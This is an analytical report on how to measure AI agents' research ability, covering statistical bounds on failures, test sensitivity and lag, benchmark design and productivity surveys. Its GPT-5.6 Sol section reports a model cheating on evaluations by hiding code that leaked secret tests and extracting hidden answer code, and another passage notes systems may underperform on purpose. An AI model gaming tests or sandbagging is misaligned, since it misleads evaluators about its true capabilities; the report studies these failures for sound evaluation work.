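$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i} \le \alpha,$$

where α is the accepted chance of wrongly clearing the agent, usually 5 percent. With no successes, this gives the 299 runs in the table. If the agent succeeds once, evaluators need 473 runs to support the same claim.

Evaluators also need more runs when they clear several capabilities at once, because each clearance is another chance to be wrong. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of capabilities. To clear ten capabilities this way, evaluators would need 528 runs for each, with no successes.

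Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential procedure, which checks the results after every run, needs up to 40 percent fewer runs on average when the capability is absent. But any procedure with the same guarantee needs at least 299 runs for a 1 percent threshold, because an agent with a true success rate of 1 percent has a more than 5 percent chance of failing every run in a shorter series. The saving is therefore relative to longer plans that allow for some successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

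Studies that compare people working with and without an AI system have a similar weakness. A small study may find "no significant difference" simply because it is small. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends enough participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If no effect appears, it recommends testing whether the true effect lies within limits set in advance. The paper also recommends lenient corrections for multiple tests, because a significant result in these studies is a warning that a strict correction could hide. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi advise stricter corrections for their test, where a significant result clears the system.

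A company will also probably overstate the agent's success rate if it uses the upper bound as the estimate in its risk calculations. After 60 failures, the bound is 5 percent, but a Bayesian analysis that starts with every rate equally likely gives an average of 1.6 percent, and another common starting assumption (Jeffreys' prior) gives 0.8 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such "noninformative" assumptions can conflict and that cautious bounds can backfire in later decisions. It recommends using all the available information and carrying the full range of uncertainty into those decisions.

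### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, rejects the view that safety tests are nearly worthless and calculates what they can establish. Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. Suppose an unsafe system produces a harmful result in a share $p_u$ of trials and an acceptable system in a smaller share $p_s$. If n independent trials produce no harmful result, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

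$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

With 520 trials and rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, this factor is 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds almost fourteenfold. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it is 0.77, and the same clean result hardly changes them. The lowest unsafe rate at which a clean result can reach a chosen factor τ is roughly

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)},$$

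where $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of trials the evaluators can afford and r is $p_s/p_u$. With 100,000 trials and r at one half, evaluators can halve the odds as long as the unsafe rate is above 0.0014 percent. With 60 long research runs, it has to be above 2.3 percent.

Kaur derives τ from the costs of the two errors and the prior odds, by the same reasoning as the action probability. In the earlier example, where a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm and 10 percent of systems were dangerous, a clear result had to multiply the odds of danger by 0.45 or less before the company could safely wait. A clear result multiplies them by 0.08 on the generous test and by 0.42 on the realistic test, so the second figure is only just low enough.

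Improving a test can provide more evidence than running it more times. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, the test procedure succeeds on 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failure then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold, as much as a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1 percent. But if the procedure also succeeds on 85 percent of acceptable systems, a failure cuts those odds by only a third. Hints could similarly weaken the evidence from a failed research test if they let weak agents pass almost as often as strong ones.

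To find out how often a test catches dangerous systems, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the ability being tested. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish their scores. For an ability that no earlier system has had, there may be no suitable model.

Kaur's results are compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's because they concern different claims. One reproducible success shows that a system can do a task. No number of failures can prove that it is unable to, but failures can show that its success rate is low under the test conditions.

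### What the bound covers, and what it costs

The bound applies only to the tasks and affordances in the test. Suppose an agent fails 299 two-hour runs without internet access. Its success rate on such runs is probably below 1 percent, but it might succeed most of the time if given three days and a program that scores each attempt. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. In CyberSecEval 2, for example, more runs with the original scaffold would only have made the 5 percent figure more precise.

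Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't satisfy the requirement for independent runs. If an agent lacks an idea that a task requires, it will probably fail that task every time. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where m is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs on each of 30 tasks, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of trials from 300 to about 158 and raises the approximate bound from 1 to 1.9 percent. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 percent. Kaur treats these adjusted bounds as a rough guide. Kaur also counts a long series of attempts, each building on the last, as one trial, so a three-day run containing a hundred experiments counts only once.

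This makes multi-day research tests expensive. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, found that the cost of running a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need for it. By that rule, a 40-hour task costs about 20 times as much as a two-hour one. Computing power adds to the cost when the agent has to train models. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, 299 three-day runs would cost about $0.5 million with eight chips each, which a leading developer could easily afford, and about $65 million with 1,000 chips each. Evaluators would also have to write and check hundreds of separate research problems, and existing test suites contain few long ones.

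Some claims about AI research need fewer runs. An agent that could replace a company's research engineers would have to succeed often on ordinary engineering tasks, and five straight failures on suitable, independent tasks are enough to rule out a success rate of 50 percent. Low success rates matter most when a company can run many attempts and easily recognise the good ones. An agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. The company can find the fastest code by timing each attempt, but it may have to test all 60 research ideas to find a promising one.

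All these calculations assume that the agent is trying, and a system may also underperform on purpose.

### How late the answer arrives

Bova and colleagues model how the detection delay depends on testing effort. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, rank tests by the level of danger they can detect, and give each level a sensitivity that depends on how much effort has gone into testing it. A system fails every test above its true level, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which it passes. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, so the model leaves out false alarms.

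If the sensitivity above the threshold is a constant k, the chance that the tests still have not detected the crossing once the true level is x points past it is

$$e^{-kx}.$$

The simulations use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5, and the true level rises by one point per time step. Making the tests four times as sensitive cut the average lag from 1.5 steps to 0.5. If a step were four months, the lag would fall from six months to two. The less sensitive tests missed the crossing altogether in just under 10 percent of cases.

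These results correspond to sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5. Bova and colleagues then cut both sensitivities to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The weaker programme could now detect the crossing over one point at a sensitivity of 0.5 and four points at 0.1, so its chance of missing it was $e^{-(0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4)}$, or about 40 percent. The stronger programme's chance was only about 10 percent, because it usually detected the crossing before level 6. When the researchers put the threshold above level 6, both programmes missed the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

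Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators divide their effort between tests at the threshold and tests near their current estimate. Evaluators who test only at the threshold would not see a system approaching it and might have no response ready. Testing only near the current estimate can leave them further behind as systems improve. Bova and colleagues also find that evaluators who start late have to invest more in less time for even a moderate chance of detecting danger. The test sensitivities they use are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real tests of AI research.

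The way evaluators summarise results also affects the lag. Bova's later paper simulates tests from 2025 to 2030 in which evaluators on a tight budget drop the hardest tasks. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. If evaluators add up scores weighted by difficulty, dropping the hardest tasks delays detection and sometimes prevents it, since an agent can't earn points on missing tasks. If they instead fit a curve of success against task length and use it to estimate the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the delay disappears. This advantage may be smaller in practice, because the simulated agents followed a curve of the same shape with a fixed slope, whereas the slopes in the real data varied considerably.

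Results also go out of date after publication. If ability doubles every four months, a correct result that is three months old understates current ability by a factor of $2^{3/4}$, or about 1.7. After six months, the factor is 2.8. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, marks a paper down if the model it tested trails the frontier by at least 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is nearly nine months of progress at the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated for older Claude models. The audit also marks down papers that don't report whether a model had its reasoning or tools switched on, which readers need to know to interpret a failure.

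Developers try to make up for these delays by testing for easier abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this will reliably give enough warning. The dangerous ability may follow the easier ones before the next test, or they may all appear together, for example after an improvement in elicitation.

### Success under generous conditions

A passed test is also limited evidence. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it proves an ability in the test, but they note that nobody knows how well such an ability will carry over to other settings. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability has already assumed a theory of what that capability is and how it shows up in a test. For example, if an agent speeds up training code over three days of constant feedback, one evaluator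 may conclude that it is a good researcher, and another that it is good at improving code when a program scores every attempt.

Ordinary research often provides no such score. Researchers may not know whether a problem has a solution, and a promising result may turn out to be noise. Differences in reliability at each step also compound over a project. Suppose an agent completes each step 90 percent of the time with hints and 60 percent without them. If a project has five independent steps that must all succeed, the agent completes it 59 percent of the time with hints and 8 percent without.

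## How test settings change measured research ability

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which AI agents could compete with human experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven machine-learning engineering problems with time limits and a program that scores each solution. Agents outperformed the experts on small budgets but fell behind on large ones, according to a July note by METR (2026) on what agents achieve per dollar.

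A short time limit understates what an agent can do, but it may understate human experts' ability even more. A company that compares the two after an hour might conclude that the agent outperforms its staff, when a week-long test would show that the staff do better.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, suggests that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all, which would explain why they solve many problems cheaply and then stop making progress. METR similarly suggests that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once it has found them, a second run at the same price adds little.

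### Newer comparisons with experts

The models that METR tested in 2024 are out of date, and today's strongest models no longer always fall behind. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and last up to 120 hours.

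Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison favored the experts in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged six runs of the model on each problem but took the best human attempt.

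Jaffe and Sherburn's choice of measure also affects how fast progress appears. Compute efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, relative to the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, its estimate of the probability that better choice of experiments alone would drive runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency grows as fast in leading companies' research as on the small problems in their study.

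METR's July test was less favourable to agents. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to 85.56 seconds, and METR started its agents from that record. It spent up to $10,000 on a run.

Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. Below that budget, the agent is better value. If a(E) is the agent's gain in percent after spending E dollars, and people need c dollars for each 1 percent, the horizon is the value of E at which

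$$a(E) = \frac{E}{c}.$$

METR estimated c at about $2,500 for each 1 percent, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. That gave a horizon of $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. But the estimate of c is very uncertain, and the horizon depends heavily on it. For the same work by the agent, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if c were $1,000 and $14,400 if c were $10,000.

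The scores agents recorded during their runs also overstated their progress, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will keep some lucky ones. When METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Opus 4.8's gain was about 1.5 percent. The contest maintainer estimated that the changes good enough to accept made up about 60 percent of that gain, for an improvement of 0.9 percent.

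METR's setup probably made the agents look less efficient than they could be. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better scaffold would cut this considerably, though it doubts that the largest gains would grow much. The test also did not measure how much a person and an agent could achieve together.

### Getting an agent to use its budget

A generous time limit makes no difference if the agent stops early. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on long AI research tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for little more than an hour per task on average, and probably often stopped before fully using the available time. In early experiments for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, agents often ended a session without a complete submission.

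*DeltaML-Bench* (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve on real research code. A Claude model stopped after 0.8 hours on average and succeeded 19.8 percent of the time, while GPT-5 worked for 3.4 hours in the same scaffold and succeeded 49 percent of the time. The models differ in other ways, so the longer working time may not have caused the higher success rate. Still, an evaluator who lets such an agent decide when to stop is measuring its tendency to stop early as well as its ability. For this reason, METR used a scaffold that prompted agents to continue in the NanoGPT runs.

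An agent's results also depend on how much time it believes it has. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) gave a DeepSeek model almost identical instructions with different time limits. Longer limits led to better final results, but performance after the same amount of time also varied with the limit, apparently because the agent divided its time differently between exploring and refining. An evaluator therefore can't use the first two hours of a longer run to measure how an agent would do with a two-hour limit.

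The system in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) runs quick pilot experiments to decide which research idea is better. It chose more accurately when it received feedback on which experiment to run next, and also when its instructions exaggerated the time it had left. Its accuracy fell significantly when it had to run its pilots on a CPU instead of a GPU.

Evaluators can also spend the same budget in different ways. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave agents up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on open-ended problems. At first the agents gained more from continuing than they would have from repeated fresh attempts, but later they gained less. On one packing puzzle, three medium-length sessions beat a single long one by 264 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. They beat ten short sessions by 355 points. On that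 scale, a lead of D points corresponds to a winning probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

so the three sessions would produce the better solution about 82 percent of the time against the long one and 89 percent against the ten short ones. An evaluator who ran only one long session would have underestimated the agent at no saving in cost. Liu and colleagues also compared agents with past contestants on a programming contest and found the same reversal as in RE-Bench: the best people overtook the agents within days.

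*FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A simple procedure that kept making small improvements to its current solution did almost as well as the best agent that searched many branches. More thinking may help somewhat. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and it cost 53 percent more. The 95 percent interval (0.86 to 2.18) extends below 1, however, so there may have been no gain.

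### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of its tasks and runs the agent six times on each task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a 10-hour horizon need not work for 10 hours.

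In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and arrived at three very different time horizons. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

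METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and when it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the lowest estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. On the highest estimate, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

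The range is so wide partly because METR has few very long tasks. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. When METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. The two higher estimates therefore extend the curve well past the tasks that could support it.

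An invented example shows how sensitive such an extension can be. Suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours follows

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent succeeds on 80 percent of 4-hour tasks and 40 percent of 16-hour tasks, so the horizon is about 12 hours. If evaluators decide to accept some cheating and raise the second figure to 70 percent, the curve becomes much flatter and the horizon jumps to about 141 hours. They have changed their judgment of three in ten of the 16-hour runs, and the estimate has grown twelvefold.

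None of METR's three ways of scoring is clearly right. Counting every run in which the agent exploits a bug as a failure could miss a capability, because the agent might have solved the task honestly without the bug. Counting these runs as successes credits the agent with engineering it didn't do. Discarding them overstates the agent's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do. METR did not regard any of the figures, including the 11.3 hours, as a robust measurement.

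METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post. METR said that it had changed no conclusions as a result, but it advised the public not to treat the assessment as formal oversight.

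METR says that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their prompts and task wording to discourage cheating, and their auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Changing the tasks or test infrastructure can also change a model's estimated time horizon, even when there is no dispute over cheating. When METR changed both in January 2026, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, while the estimates for two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent (METR, 2026).

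### Taking away the score and the hints

Most of these tests give the agent a clear goal and a program that measures progress. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically. The people METR times to set its standards also know little about each task's background, so they are probably slower than a company's own staff would be. A 10-hour horizon may therefore correspond to less than 10 hours of an experienced employee's work.

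Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a clear score directly. On four of their problems, they stopped telling the model how they would score its solution and took away the validation data it had used to check its progress. Claude Opus 5.0's compute efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 times to 0.057 times.

With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score, so the comparison understates how well the models would do against experts who lacked it. In almost every run, both models built their own tests to try to make up for the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test set, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and got poor predictions.

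Hints may make little difference on some tasks. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) took away three agents' hints about the data, and their success rates changed by between −4 and +2 percentage points. The hints had sometimes misled the agents on questions that didn't require hints. The questions were about databases, and an agent can often find the missing information by looking in the database. A hint about which research idea will work could help far more, because finding that out may take most of a project. NanoGPT contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

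Researchers routinely search the literature, so a test without internet access is likely to underestimate an agent. But if the solution is online, an agent with access may find it and receive credit for discovering it. *Into the Unknown* allows internet access because the papers' original authors have confirmed that its research directions have no known published counterpart. METR had to choose a recent starting point for the NanoGPT runs, because an agent that already knew about later records would have seemed more capable than it was.

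### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions with no automatic score, using a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

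One test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to tell when new data differ from what a model for tables expects. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, further credits for experiments, full internet access and AI reviewers it could consult.

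The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, used hundreds of hours of chip time and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

Both authors nevertheless rejected the finished papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their best ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them quickly. In the project on tables, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no good method existed. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and weakened their claims but did not start again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

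Weak elicitation could explain some of the agent's poor results. A fault in the scaffold forced the agent to restart 14 times in one project and 5 times in the other, and it lost some of its context each time. The original research teams had also spent far longer on their questions and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the verdict, because the reviewers mainly objected to the choice of experiments and the reasoning. The model's reasoning setting did make a difference, since trial runs with it switched off produced papers so poor that nobody sent them to the reviewers.

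As a check, the team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

The design also favours harsh judgments in some ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged them to make a negative result look better. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median 30 percent chance of a "weak accept" or better. Of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering,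 9 expected errors that the agent couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic.

Two failures are also weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Under the formula for repeated failures, they rule out only success rates above 78 percent, and the rerun on the same question adds less evidence than an independent trial would. The quality of the papers is stronger evidence than their number, since neither came close to acceptance.

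Opus 4.8's results were sharply different on the tests with automatic scores. In TasteVal, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a wide interval that includes 1. An evaluator who saw only that figure could have reported an AI researcher close to expert level, while one who saw only the reviews could have reported a competent engineer that can't do original research. The second description is the better guide to whether a company could hand over a whole project. It doesn't rule out a large speed-up, because Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open questions and how much on improving a known score. Newer models may also do better, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal.

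### Testers with only a few days

Outside evaluators often have less time with a model than these studies required. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation, because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

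Testers who evaluate a model before its release often have to share a single connection to it with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests they can send. Large or thorough tests may not finish in time. These limits make testers more likely to miss capabilities, because they drop the longest tasks, run fewer attempts and have little time to improve the scaffold. Testers also have less time to check for cheating and lucky results, so a hurried evaluation can produce false alarms.

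Developers give evaluators this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with companies, and that this dependence is largely to blame for short testing windows and limited access. But OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, along with the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, on their questions because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

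### The likely direction of error

The table is based on the assumption that evaluators apply the result to a company's own research. In that setting, an agent may have weeks to work, plenty of compute and expert help, but often no clear score.

| Design choice | Likely error | Evidence and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Short budget | Missed capability | Comparing agents with experts on the same short budget can cause a false alarm, as RE-Bench showed |
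| Weak elicitation | Missed capability | Some agents stop after about an hour; in work by Liu and colleagues, splitting one long session into three improved results at no extra cost |
| Limited access for testers | Missed capability | Less time to check results can also let false alarms through |
| Clean specification | False alarm | Opus 4.8 came close to experts in TasteVal, but Kirgis and colleagues saw both of its papers rejected |
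| Automatic scoring | False alarm | Two models' apparent gains vanished when METR re-ran their solutions |
| Hints | False alarm | Small effects on database questions, where some hints misled the agents; probably larger when the hint supplies the research idea |
| Cheating counted as success | False alarm | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon rose from 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| Cheating counted as failure | Missed capability | The agent might have solved some of the same tasks honestly |

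## Surveys, self-reports and company claims

Companies also estimate how much AI speeds up real work by asking their staff or counting the code they produce. These methods are inexpensive but tend to overestimate the gain. People who know this may overcorrect and miss a real gain.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

The best evidence that people misjudge their own gains comes from an experiment METR ran in early 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks averaging two hours each. The tasks came from large public software projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers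 mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

The researchers measured the effect as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
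| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers' belief that AI saved them time barely changed after they did the work, even though using it had slowed them down. They chose to use AI despite being free to do any task without it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. Several were specific to this setting, where experts worked to very high standards on code they already knew well. The researchers warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

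### Newer tools, weaker evidence

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both confidence intervals include zero.

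METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

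Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5 percent of the time on nine of them and 90 percent on the tenth. If she keeps the tenth out of the study, the researchers will measure a saving of 5 percent, but the saving across all ten is 13.5 percent.

Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the change and is redesigning the study. The tools have since improved, but these problems make it much harder to repeat the careful measurement that showed the 2025 speed-up was false.

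### METR's survey

METR turned to a survey after experiments ran into difficulty. From February to April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It published the results in May.

METR asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked respondents how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what share of the value they would still have produced without AI.

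The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. On one of METR's value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

The gap between speed and value arises partly because people take on different work when AI makes it quick to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, the speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. But the academic would never have built the site by hand, and it may add very little to the research.

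METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but they apply only to tasks that staff had chosen to give to the agent.

METR has several reasons to doubt even the value figures. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of two more. It thought a fifth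 had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that the gain was better described as speed than as value.

The survey's estimate for March 2025 can be roughly checked against the trial. Respondents remembered a gain of 1.3x, close to what the developers in the trial believed at the time, but the trial measured a slowdown, to 0.84x (1/1.19). This doesn't prove that the survey was wrong about 2025, because the two groups are different and the survey figure concerns value while the trial figure concerns time. It does suggest that respondents were remembering the same impression the trial had shown to be mistaken.

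### What eight times as much code implies

Companies can also count output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a post on METR's site, Kwa (2026) worked out what this would mean for a researcher's total output. He was giving his own view and noted that others at METR disagree.

He starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function. If a researcher produces a quantity $q_c$ of code and $q_o$ of everything else, total output is

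$$Y = q_c^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta},$$

where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. Kwa takes β to be one half. If code output rises by a factor of 8 and the rest stays the same, total output rises by $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.83.

The rest of the work limits the gain, as waiting for training runs did in the earlier 100-day example. In the extreme case, each finding requires a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instant, a researcher who had split a 40-hour week evenly between coding and other work could spend all 40 hours on the other work. She would then produce twice as many findings and need twice as much code. Her code output could rise eightfold only if she wrote code she didn't need.

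Most real work lies somewhere between these cases. Economists describe how easily more of one input can make up for less of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 in the extreme case and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. If AI makes each hour of coding g times as productive, and the researcher then divides her time as well as possible, her total output rises by a factor of

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},$$

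and her code output by a factor of

$$M = g^{\sigma}\, U^{1-\sigma}.$$

Kwa sets M at 8 and solves for the rest:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The gain hardly changes from row to row. If code is of little use without other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for that other work. Kwa thinks that researchers at Anthropic still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding and that the coding speed-up is below 23x, so he rules out values of σ under 0.5.

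The calculation assumes that new lines of code are as good as old ones. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a gain of between 1.84x and 2.08x. Staff may also write code because it is fun, or build things of little use. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's task dependencies and a complete rewrite of a statistical method for one quick check. After allowing for all this, his central estimate is about 2.5x.

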